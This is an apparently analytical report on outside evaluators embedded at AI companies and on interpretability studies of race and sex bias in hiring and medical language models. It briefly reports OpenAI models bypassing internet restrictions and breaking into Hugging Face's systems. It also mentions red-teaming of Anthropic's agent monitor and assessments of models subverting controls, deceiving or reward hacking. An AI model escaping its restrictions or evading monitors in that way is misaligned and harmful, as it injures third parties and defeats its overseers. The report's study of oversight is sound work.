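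In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of advanced AI to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The developers must also publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, though a biased hiring tool is unlikely to count as one.

### The first outsiders inside the companies

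Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models by sending inputs through an interface that the company had set up. The evaluation group METR got somewhat more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating companies let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, and decided which parts METR could disclose.

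In March, METR also carried out the first embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside an AI company with access to its systems and staff. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that this uncovered several vulnerabilities Anthropic hadn't known about.

The next embedded assessment followed an accident during internal testing, in which OpenAI's models bypassed restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July and August, staff from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved.

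OpenAI's limits on access kept the investigators from querying the model involved, so they couldn't test an explanation by repeating part of the incident with one condition changed. They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. Because the incident was so large, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The inquiry examined the agents' behaviour. An accountability researcher would also want to know who approved the test, who was supposed to be watching, and what OpenAI owed Hugging Face afterwards. The researcher could probably learn more about those questions from interviews and internal records than from the model's activations.

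### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed on 12 September, promising independent evaluators access like that of employees, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

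Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture's staff will look for weaknesses in Anthropic's newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluations, though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

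OpenAI published its own plans four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company listed four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. OpenAI also wanted time to fix any problems before assessors published their findings.

To make assessments credible, outside experts Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, plus anything else they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. Assessments would run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information from a report, but not a finding just because it disliked it, and the evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions. The company would then publish a plan for responding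 to the evaluators' recommendations.

On 29 September, Apollo Research similarly argued for employee-level access. It said that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### Control over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cited two people familiar with the discussions who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. Proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators at work and preventing an evaluator from being embedded at two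 companies at once.

A third person told Reuters that, to judge a risk, an evaluator may need information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property. Accountability researchers would face this problem in the hiring case, where the vendor's choice of past hiring decisions as training data could be both a trade secret and the best evidence of why the model favours some applicants.

The report relies on anonymous sources, and companies often start negotiations by asking for more than they expect to get. But OpenAI had openly claimed such control before. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. The contracts required testers to submit their work to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing it, and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed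 publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several testers published their results.

### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. The table gives their main tasks.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will work with |
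|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Selected models, saved versions from during training, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them and improve alignment | Model internals, using Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error | Versions of the model from that run, with records of its training, testing and monitoring |
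| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting high scores in training by unintended means) | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Only Goodfire's task is explicitly to analyse the inside of a network. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems fair, and it makes Goodfire's project the least like an independent audit of the four. The other three projects rely at least partly on outputs and internal records, which accountability researchers know how to use.

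Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any assessor's terms of access. Those terms fall well short of what Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend.

| Condition | Recommendation | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Access | The same as employees who do similar work | Selected models and records, "not comparable" to employee-level access |
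| Further requests | Granted unless the company has a specific reason to refuse | OpenAI decides, and Transluce can report the decision |
| Removal of information | A narrow right to remove sensitive details | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Unresolved problems | Go to the board or another oversight body | Can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

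Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, since evaluators wanted to work inside the companies largely to examine such models. The safety committee will get the complete report. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce is taking no payment and hopes to begin a broader assessment in early 2027.

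Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

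These terms are better than those in the 2025 contracts, which let OpenAI refuse to approve a publication. Readers will at least know when missing evidence affected a conclusion. But OpenAI has so far given less access than Altman promised, as Transluce's description confirms.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and isn't on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees help outside researchers learn what they are missing.

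OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

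That reply doesn't fully answer Von Arx. An assessor who has to ask the company for an interview must already know whom to interview, and an employee with a complaint may not want the company to know about the conversation. Investigators of workplace discrimination face the same problem when an employer chooses which staff they can interview.

### Whom the companies chose

Apart from Accenture, the companies have mostly chosen organisations that specialise in AI safety or interpretability. Transluce is probably the closest to accountability research, because it investigates AI incidents and studies child safety and manipulation as well as agents that act against instructions. But its pilot at OpenAI covers only the company's alignment tests.

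None of the tasks OpenAI has announced for the four assessors involves discrimination, working conditions or the rights of people judged by an AI system. The division between present and future harms is not exact, since Transluce's work on manipulation could reveal a harm that users already experience, and an unreliable monitor could affect people today. But a rejected job applicant would find little in these assessments to support a complaint.

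OpenAI announced only whom it had chosen, so it is unclear whether any accountability organisation asked for this kind of access. Accountability groups may have asked and been turned down, or decided that their time was better spent elsewhere. They might also fear that a confidentiality agreement would stop them from helping the people they represent.

OpenAI consults experts on some present harms. Its 2025 account of outside testing mentions a network of physicians and a council on well-being and AI, which advise it on mental health. An adviser's role is to answer the company's questions, rather than to investigate what the company says and publish the result, as an assessor can.

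Brundage and colleagues propose a broader audit that would cover errors that harm users, addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm. Auditors would also check whether companies follow applicable regulations, which could include discrimination law. The companies could adopt this scope without inventing a new type of assessment. An embedded team might, for example, check whether the company tests its models on paired CVs, whether it acts on the results, and what it tells businesses that build hiring tools.

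Access to an AI company would still show an accountability researcher only part of the hiring case. The retailer has the applications and knows which ones the recruiter read, while the vendor knows how it adapted the model. The researcher might learn more from six weeks at the vendor than six weeks at OpenAI.

### Ways to widen access

A legal duty to provide access would cover companies that don't offer it voluntarily. The European Commission could issue guidelines on what "appropriate" access means, as Apollo Research suggests, and could treat access to the model separately from access to documents. An auditor could then get comprehensive records without the company exposing its weights. Companies would still need secure ways to share documents, because leaks can help competitors or attackers.

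Lawmakers would also have to decide who qualifies as an auditor. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and a body that oversees auditors, like the one that supervises the accountants of American public companies. The group includes staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, who know the work well but whose organisations could gain from such a system. If an accreditation body recognised only technical skills, it could shut out employment lawyers and social scientists. It could avoid this by accrediting whole teams, and Brundage and colleagues already suggest that organisations combine their expertise.

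Secure facilities depend more on the companies. A company can give evaluators temporary accounts, require them to use its own devices, and limit what they take away. On-site evaluators may still see sensitive material by accident, and employees have to spend time supervising them. A university or government institute could host a facility instead, making evaluators less dependent on the company. But if the company put its weights there, thieves would have a second place to steal them from.

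Better technology might reduce these risks. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine safeguards that protect both evaluators and a company's model data during remote evaluations. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, can run an evaluator's private test on a company's private model without showing either side the other's data. A zero-knowledge proof could show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues say such tools must become more efficient before they can be used reliably at scale, and that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

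No current arrangement can fully rule out deception by the company. On Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale of audits, only the top level would do so, and they say the top two levels are not yet feasible. They want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund the research needed to reach those levels.

A shared platform would probably be the most useful option for internals researchers. Public funders can expand NDIF without asking any AI company, as long as strong open-weight models remain available. For closed models, the companies would have to offer a similar service themselves, and even a few results could reveal something about a model's design. A list of activations, for instance, shows how many numbers a layer produces. A company could return only the pass rates before and after an experiment, but then researchers would have to trust that the steps in between had worked.

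The team studying the hiring model may not need to wait for any of this. The vendor could run a few agreed experiments on its adapted version while the team watched, and share its records of how it trained the model. The retailer could require both in its next contract.

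## Studies that used model internals to answer accountability questions

Researchers have already run experiments close to the hypothetical one on the hiring model. Four papers from 2025 use activations to study whether language models discriminate by race or sex. Two concern hiring or college admissions, and two concern medicine. None of them addresses recourse or liability.

### Correcting hiring decisions from inside the model

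Karvonen and Marks (2025) began *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* with an ordinary output audit. They took 111 real CVs from the IT sector, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

The warnings worked with short prompts, where interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than two percentage points in four open-weight models. When Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as Meta's name, location and description of its culture, the same warnings stopped working. The gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

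Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. An auditor who tested only for discrimination against Black applicants would have missed these gaps. The gaps in the closed models stayed about the same without Meta's language about diversity, which had seemed a likely cause.

Asking the closed models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, except when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Their written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name suggested a different group.

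To correct the open-weight models, Karvonen and Marks ran them on a separate set of invented scenarios that varied the person's race or gender. They averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and divided each entry by its usual spread. This gave them one direction for race and another for gender.

Deleting these directions left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so Karvonen and Marks instead set every applicant's value along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Dividing the direction (3, 4) from the earlier example by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). An applicant with activations (5, 5) has a value of 7 along it. If the two groups average 8 and 4, the midpoint is 6, which is 1 below the applicant's value. Subtracting (0.6, 0.8) once from the activations gives (4.4, 4.2), which has a value of 6. After the edit,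 applicants of every race have the same value along the direction, and nothing else in their activations changes. The edit runs at every layer and on every word or word fragment.

The gap was usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points, with the largest drop in the smallest model.

Hiding names would be a simpler remedy, so Karvonen and Marks also tested CVs without them. They added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and intervening on the race direction, which was derived from scenarios with names, greatly reduced that gap too. A college can signal other things, such as prestige, but the result suggests that the direction captures more than names.

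The internal edit clearly worked better than prompting in this study, but Karvonen and Marks did not compare it with fine-tuning, and their prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that real recruiters use.

### A correction that did not travel well

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had more trouble with two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They invented university and job applicants whose names suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or white.

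Their bias score compares a model's decisions on four copies of an application that differ only in the race the name suggests. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. Each application's score is the standard deviation of the four decisions (a measure of their spread) multiplied by 100, and the bias score is the average over all applications. An application scores 50 if the model accepts two copies and rejects two, and 0 if it makes the same decision on all four.

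Nguyen and Tan then looked for the part of Gemma's activations that represents race. At the best layer for each task, they searched for 500 directions in the 2,048-dimensional activation space. In the search, they replaced one applicant's activations along candidate directions with another's. If Lakesha's replaced Connor's, the swap succeeded when the model made the decision it would make for an applicant with Connor's qualifications and Lakesha's name. The best set of directions passed this test about 85% of the time. To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan set every applicant's activations along those directions to the average.

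| Treatment of Gemma 2B | Admissions: bias score | Admissions: accepted | Hiring: bias score | Hiring: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55% | 8.6 | 64% |
| Prompt says not to discriminate | 19.6 | 30% | 20.3 | 44% |
| Race directions averaged | 5.8 | 60% | 5.3 | 67% |
| Race directions deleted | 2.6 | 63% | 0 | 0% |
| Random directions deleted | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The zeros show why a bias score needs to be reported with a second number, since a model that rejects everyone treats all races alike but is useless. Several of the other anti-bias prompts also made Gemma reject everyone, while most of them made Llama accept nearly everyone.

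Averaging was the only treatment that reduced Gemma's bias in both admissions and hiring, but it overcorrected in admissions. Gemma admitted 62% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants before averaging, and 58% and 63% afterwards. In Llama, averaging reduced the bias in admissions by about a third but did not work for hiring.

The directions also depended on how Nguyen and Tan wrote the application. When they put the same facts in a bulleted list, averaging cut Gemma's acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. Directions learned from admissions reduced the bias score in hiring from 7.3 to 2.7, but deleting random directions also reduced it, to 4.0, so much of the improvement may have had little to do with race.

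Stating race outright changed the bias. Gemma then accepted 19% of white applicants, compared with 57% to 71% of the other groups. Cyberey and colleagues saw a similar reversal in simulated criminal cases, so an auditor of either kind should test both with and without race stated outright.

Karvonen and Marks knew of this failure and deliberately tested their own directions on a different kind of text. Their directions worked better, perhaps because they edited every layer or because their models were larger. Neither paper varies those factors separately.

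### Race and sex in clinical models

When earlier researchers asked GPT-4 to invent patients with rheumatoid arthritis, 97% were women, compared with about 66% of real patients. In the first of the medical studies, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues studied similar biases in the open model OLMo-7B because they couldn't inspect GPT-4's activations. When OLMo-7B invented patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women.

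Researchers recorded a model's activations for the word "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted them at one middle layer while the model processed the name of a disease. When they doubled the strength of the inserted activations, every multiple sclerosis patient the model invented was a man, and the rest of the description changed little. Race was harder to change because the model stored it across more layers.

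Next, the researchers took 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety and asked OLMo whether each patient was at risk of depression. When testing the effect of sex, they first removed words that revealed the patient's sex. They then used activations to assign each patient a sex or race. OLMo predicted depression 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men, and 8.3 points more often for Black patients than for white patients.

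Ahsan and colleagues got similar results from a much simpler test, stating the patient's sex or race in the prompt. The gaps were 3.6 points for sex and 4.3 for race. The internal test found a larger racial gap, but that estimate was uncertain by 5.8 points either way, so the difference could easily be noise. It might also reflect a bias that doesn't appear when the prompt states race, and looking for such bias was one reason for trying the method. The researchers didn't try to correct any of these gaps.

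Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders to study two Gemma-2 models. They trained a probe on hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mentioned race, to find the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white.

The top feature responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. An output test could have found this association only if the auditor had thought to look for it. The feature is therefore worth investigating, though its response to both doesn't prove that the model confuses them in practice.

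To test the feature's effect, Ahsan and Wallace strengthened it while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of patients judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed little. The models' explanations cited stress or medication but never race.

Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength of the intervention partly by how often it produced a "yes", while checking that the text stayed fluent. The two figures therefore show how far the feature can shift a model's answers, not how differently the model treats actual Black and white patients.

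Results on correcting bias were mixed. In an artificial task, the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, and 88% of them were Black. A warning against stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%. Switching off the feature also worked better than the warning for gestational hypertension and uterine fibroids.

On more realistic tasks the ranking reversed, and prompting worked better than switching off race features. Ahsan and Wallace gave the models patient notes or medical scenarios that differed only in the stated race, and asked about diagnoses or pain relief. Switching off several race features slightly reduced the gap between races in two of five tests and made no difference in the other three. A one-sentence instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four tests but overcorrected in the fifth.

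An internal method did better than prompting on CVs but worse on hospital notes. One suggested explanation is that a model may mix race with medical concepts when it reads complicated notes, so removing the race information could also remove clinical information that doctors need. Because the results differed, a regulator shouldn't assume that either method will work on a new system.

### Newer work on loans and hiring

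Other researchers have since combined the two kinds of test. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (May 2026) compares a model's mortgage approvals for applicants with Black and white names at each credit score level, then looks for bias inside the model. If the model's decisions are fair but its internals are biased, as the title suggests, an accountability researcher would have no harmed applicant to point to yet, though a lender would have a reason to keep testing.

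*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) takes pairs of candidates with identical demographic profiles, changes one label, such as disability, and measures at each layer how far the change pushes the model towards one candidate. An earlier paper, *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), adds vectors to an open model's activations to counteract the effect of race in mortgage lending.

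*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical uses of mechanistic interpretability, traces work on gender bias back to a 2020 study of GPT-2. In that study, Vig and colleagues measured which components carried gendered associations and replaced their activations.

### Who did the work and what stood in their way

| Study | Authors | Funder named | Venue named | Models opened | Result against a simpler method |
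|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | An independent researcher and one at Anthropic | Open Philanthropy, Lambda (computing) | None | Four open-weight models, 12 to 27 billion weights | Beat anti-bias prompts |
| Nguyen and Tan | Computer scientists, University of Chicago | None | None | Two open-weight models, 2 and 3 billion | Beat prompts, but failed when the format changed |
| Ahsan and colleagues | Computer scientists, Northeastern University | None | None | One open-weight model, 7 billion | Found the same direction of bias as explicit prompts |
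| Ahsan and Wallace | Computer scientists, Northeastern University | Coefficient Giving | None | Two open-weight models, 2 and 9 billion | Beat prompts on an artificial task, lost on most realistic ones |

None of the four teams appears to include a lawyer, a doctor or a social scientist. They borrowed methods from accountability research without recruiting its researchers. Both hiring studies adapt an experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent employers invented CVs that differed only in the name. A count of co-authors across the two fields would miss this borrowing.

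Differences in training evidently didn't stop these researchers from asking an accountability question, but may have limited the answers. An employment lawyer would probably have asked for job descriptions, since a court needs to know what the work requires. A doctor might have questioned whether it makes sense to predict belligerence from a hospital note.

Money seems to have been a modest obstacle. Nguyen and Tan's models each fit on a single H100 chip, and each of the Northeastern studies used two chips. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supported researchers on two of the four teams, so a safety funder can pay for work on discrimination, even if it rarely asks for such work in its calls for proposals. But Karvonen doesn't say in the acknowledgement that the grant was for this project.

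The papers are all preprints, which anyone can post, so no venue kept them from appearing. They list no conference or journal, so it's unclear whether referees from either field would have accepted them. A civil rights lawyer might never come across them, even though they are public.

The four studies did little to change standards of evidence. All four used interventions to show that something inside a model affects its answers, which is the kind of evidence internals researchers want. The CVs and hospital notes were often real, but the decisions were simulated. None of the papers identifies anyone harmed by a deployed system, or reports that an applicant, patient, employer, hospital or regulator used the findings.

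### What open models imply about closed weights

Closed weights are a weak explanation for the shortage of joint work in general. Every experiment on model internals in the table used open-weight models, and anyone with the skills and a good GPU could have repeated the 2020 work on GPT-2. If closed weights were the main reason accountability researchers don't study activations, open models should have removed that obstacle years ago.

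Limited access to model weights helps explain why the findings rarely concern the systems people encounter. A major supplier of medical records software had built GPT-4 into its product, but Ahsan and colleagues had to study OLMo instead. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of 6 to 9 points in three commercial models but could report a correction only for open models. Marks works at Anthropic, which holds Claude's weights, yet the paper doesn't test the correction on Claude.

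An employer that runs an open model could already apply the edit itself, since the code is public, but one that rents a closed model would have to ask the developer to apply it.

All of this evidence comes from completed projects. A lawyer who asked to examine a vendor's model and got no reply, or a student whose supervisor preferred benchmarks, wouldn't have produced a paper. The cases can show that some researchers can get past a barrier, but not how many others it stopped. They also aren't fully independent, because two of the four come from the same group at Northeastern. Ahsan and Wallace published a mixed result, which is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that disappointing findings don't always go unpublished.

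### The case for staying apart

Joining the two fields could also do harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for bridging particular research problems, but they accept that bridging whole communities may be undesirable, because separate groups can pursue independent lines of inquiry without "being diluted by a forced synthesis". They also warn that a push for consensus could hide disagreements about values.

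*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), a mortgage audit, shows what accountability research can find without using model internals. It examined only the outputs of language models, covering both their loan decisions and the reasons they gave for denials. Mistral's approval decisions showed almost no disparity, yet it gave applications from mostly minority neighbourhoods more reasons for denial, and different ones. Telling the models to avoid bias made them more likely to give such applicants the reason "Other", which nobody can contest. This finding about recourse came from considering what a rejected applicant receives, and a team focused on activations might not have looked there.

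A second worry concerns power. Suppose the retailer in the hiring case applies Karvonen and Marks's edit and announces that its software no longer discriminates by race. The 3,800 people whose applications no human read still couldn't appeal, and the retailer would still decide what the software ranks highly. Once the argument was about the size of the gap after the edit, few of the people involved could follow it, and most of those who could would probably work for the vendor. The edit's success would weaken the position of workers who object to automated ranking altogether.

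Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a related danger, that people invoke the other field's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing anything important. For example, a company could publish research on bias in its model's activations while refusing to disclose who was rejected.

Another complaint is that attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI already harms, which delays justice for them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* calls this the distraction argument. It is a serious objection to parts of AI safety, but it applies poorly to these four studies, because all of them are about discrimination that could happen now.

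The worry about power is harder to answer. It gives accountability researchers a reason to keep setting their own questions, but it doesn't mean they should avoid internals methods. If a vendor claims to have removed race from its model, independent auditors need to be able to check the claim rather than take the vendor's word for it. Nguyen and Tan's results suggest testing whether the edit still works when the CVs are in another format, and whether random directions work almost as well. A few people with both kinds of knowledge, working for applicants or regulators, would be enough to do this, and the fields wouldn't need to merge.

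### Internals methods in algorithmic audits

Roytburg and Miller call interpretability techniques "powerful instruments" for the deep algorithmic audits that AI ethics researchers want. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) goes further, proposing that developers build models with "audit hooks", which would log the parts of the network behind each decision. Auditors, insurers and certification bodies could then use the logs as evidence. A regulator might examine a model's circuits to confirm that its rules comply with discrimination law.

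The cases support a smaller role for internals methods, which were good at suggesting what to test, as with the feature that linked Black patients to cocaine. In one study, they also supplied a correction that worked where prompts had failed. They were much less reliable as proof of what a system does to people, and simpler tests often did as well or better.

Certification would also depend on feature labels being correct, and they can be badly wrong. Ahsan and Wallace found that a feature described in a public database as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes. An auditor who trusted the label would have ignored the feature. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes for bias-related attributes can reverse their predictions when the attribute conflicts with the answer the model is already likely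 to give. Sengupta and colleagues themselves warn of "explanation theater", persuasive accounts of a model that fail when checked. A certificate based only on circuits would run that risk with today's methods.

Questions of responsibility may need evidence other than model internals. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examines how the word probabilities of a model trained on hospital notes shift when the text describes different groups. It attributes most of the bias to amplification by the model, and less to the notes. If that is right, a developer can't simply blame the hospital's records. An auditor could reach such a conclusion from the model's probabilities and knowledge of its training text, without recording any activations.

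Roytburg and Miller also suggest that safety researchers borrow participatory methods from ethics to decide which values a system should follow. None of the four bias studies reports consulting applicants or patients about what to test. For the hiring model, this would be easy to add. The team could ask rejected applicants which parts of their CVs they suspect counted against them, test those parts with paired CVs, and examine activations only where the outputs don't make the cause clear.
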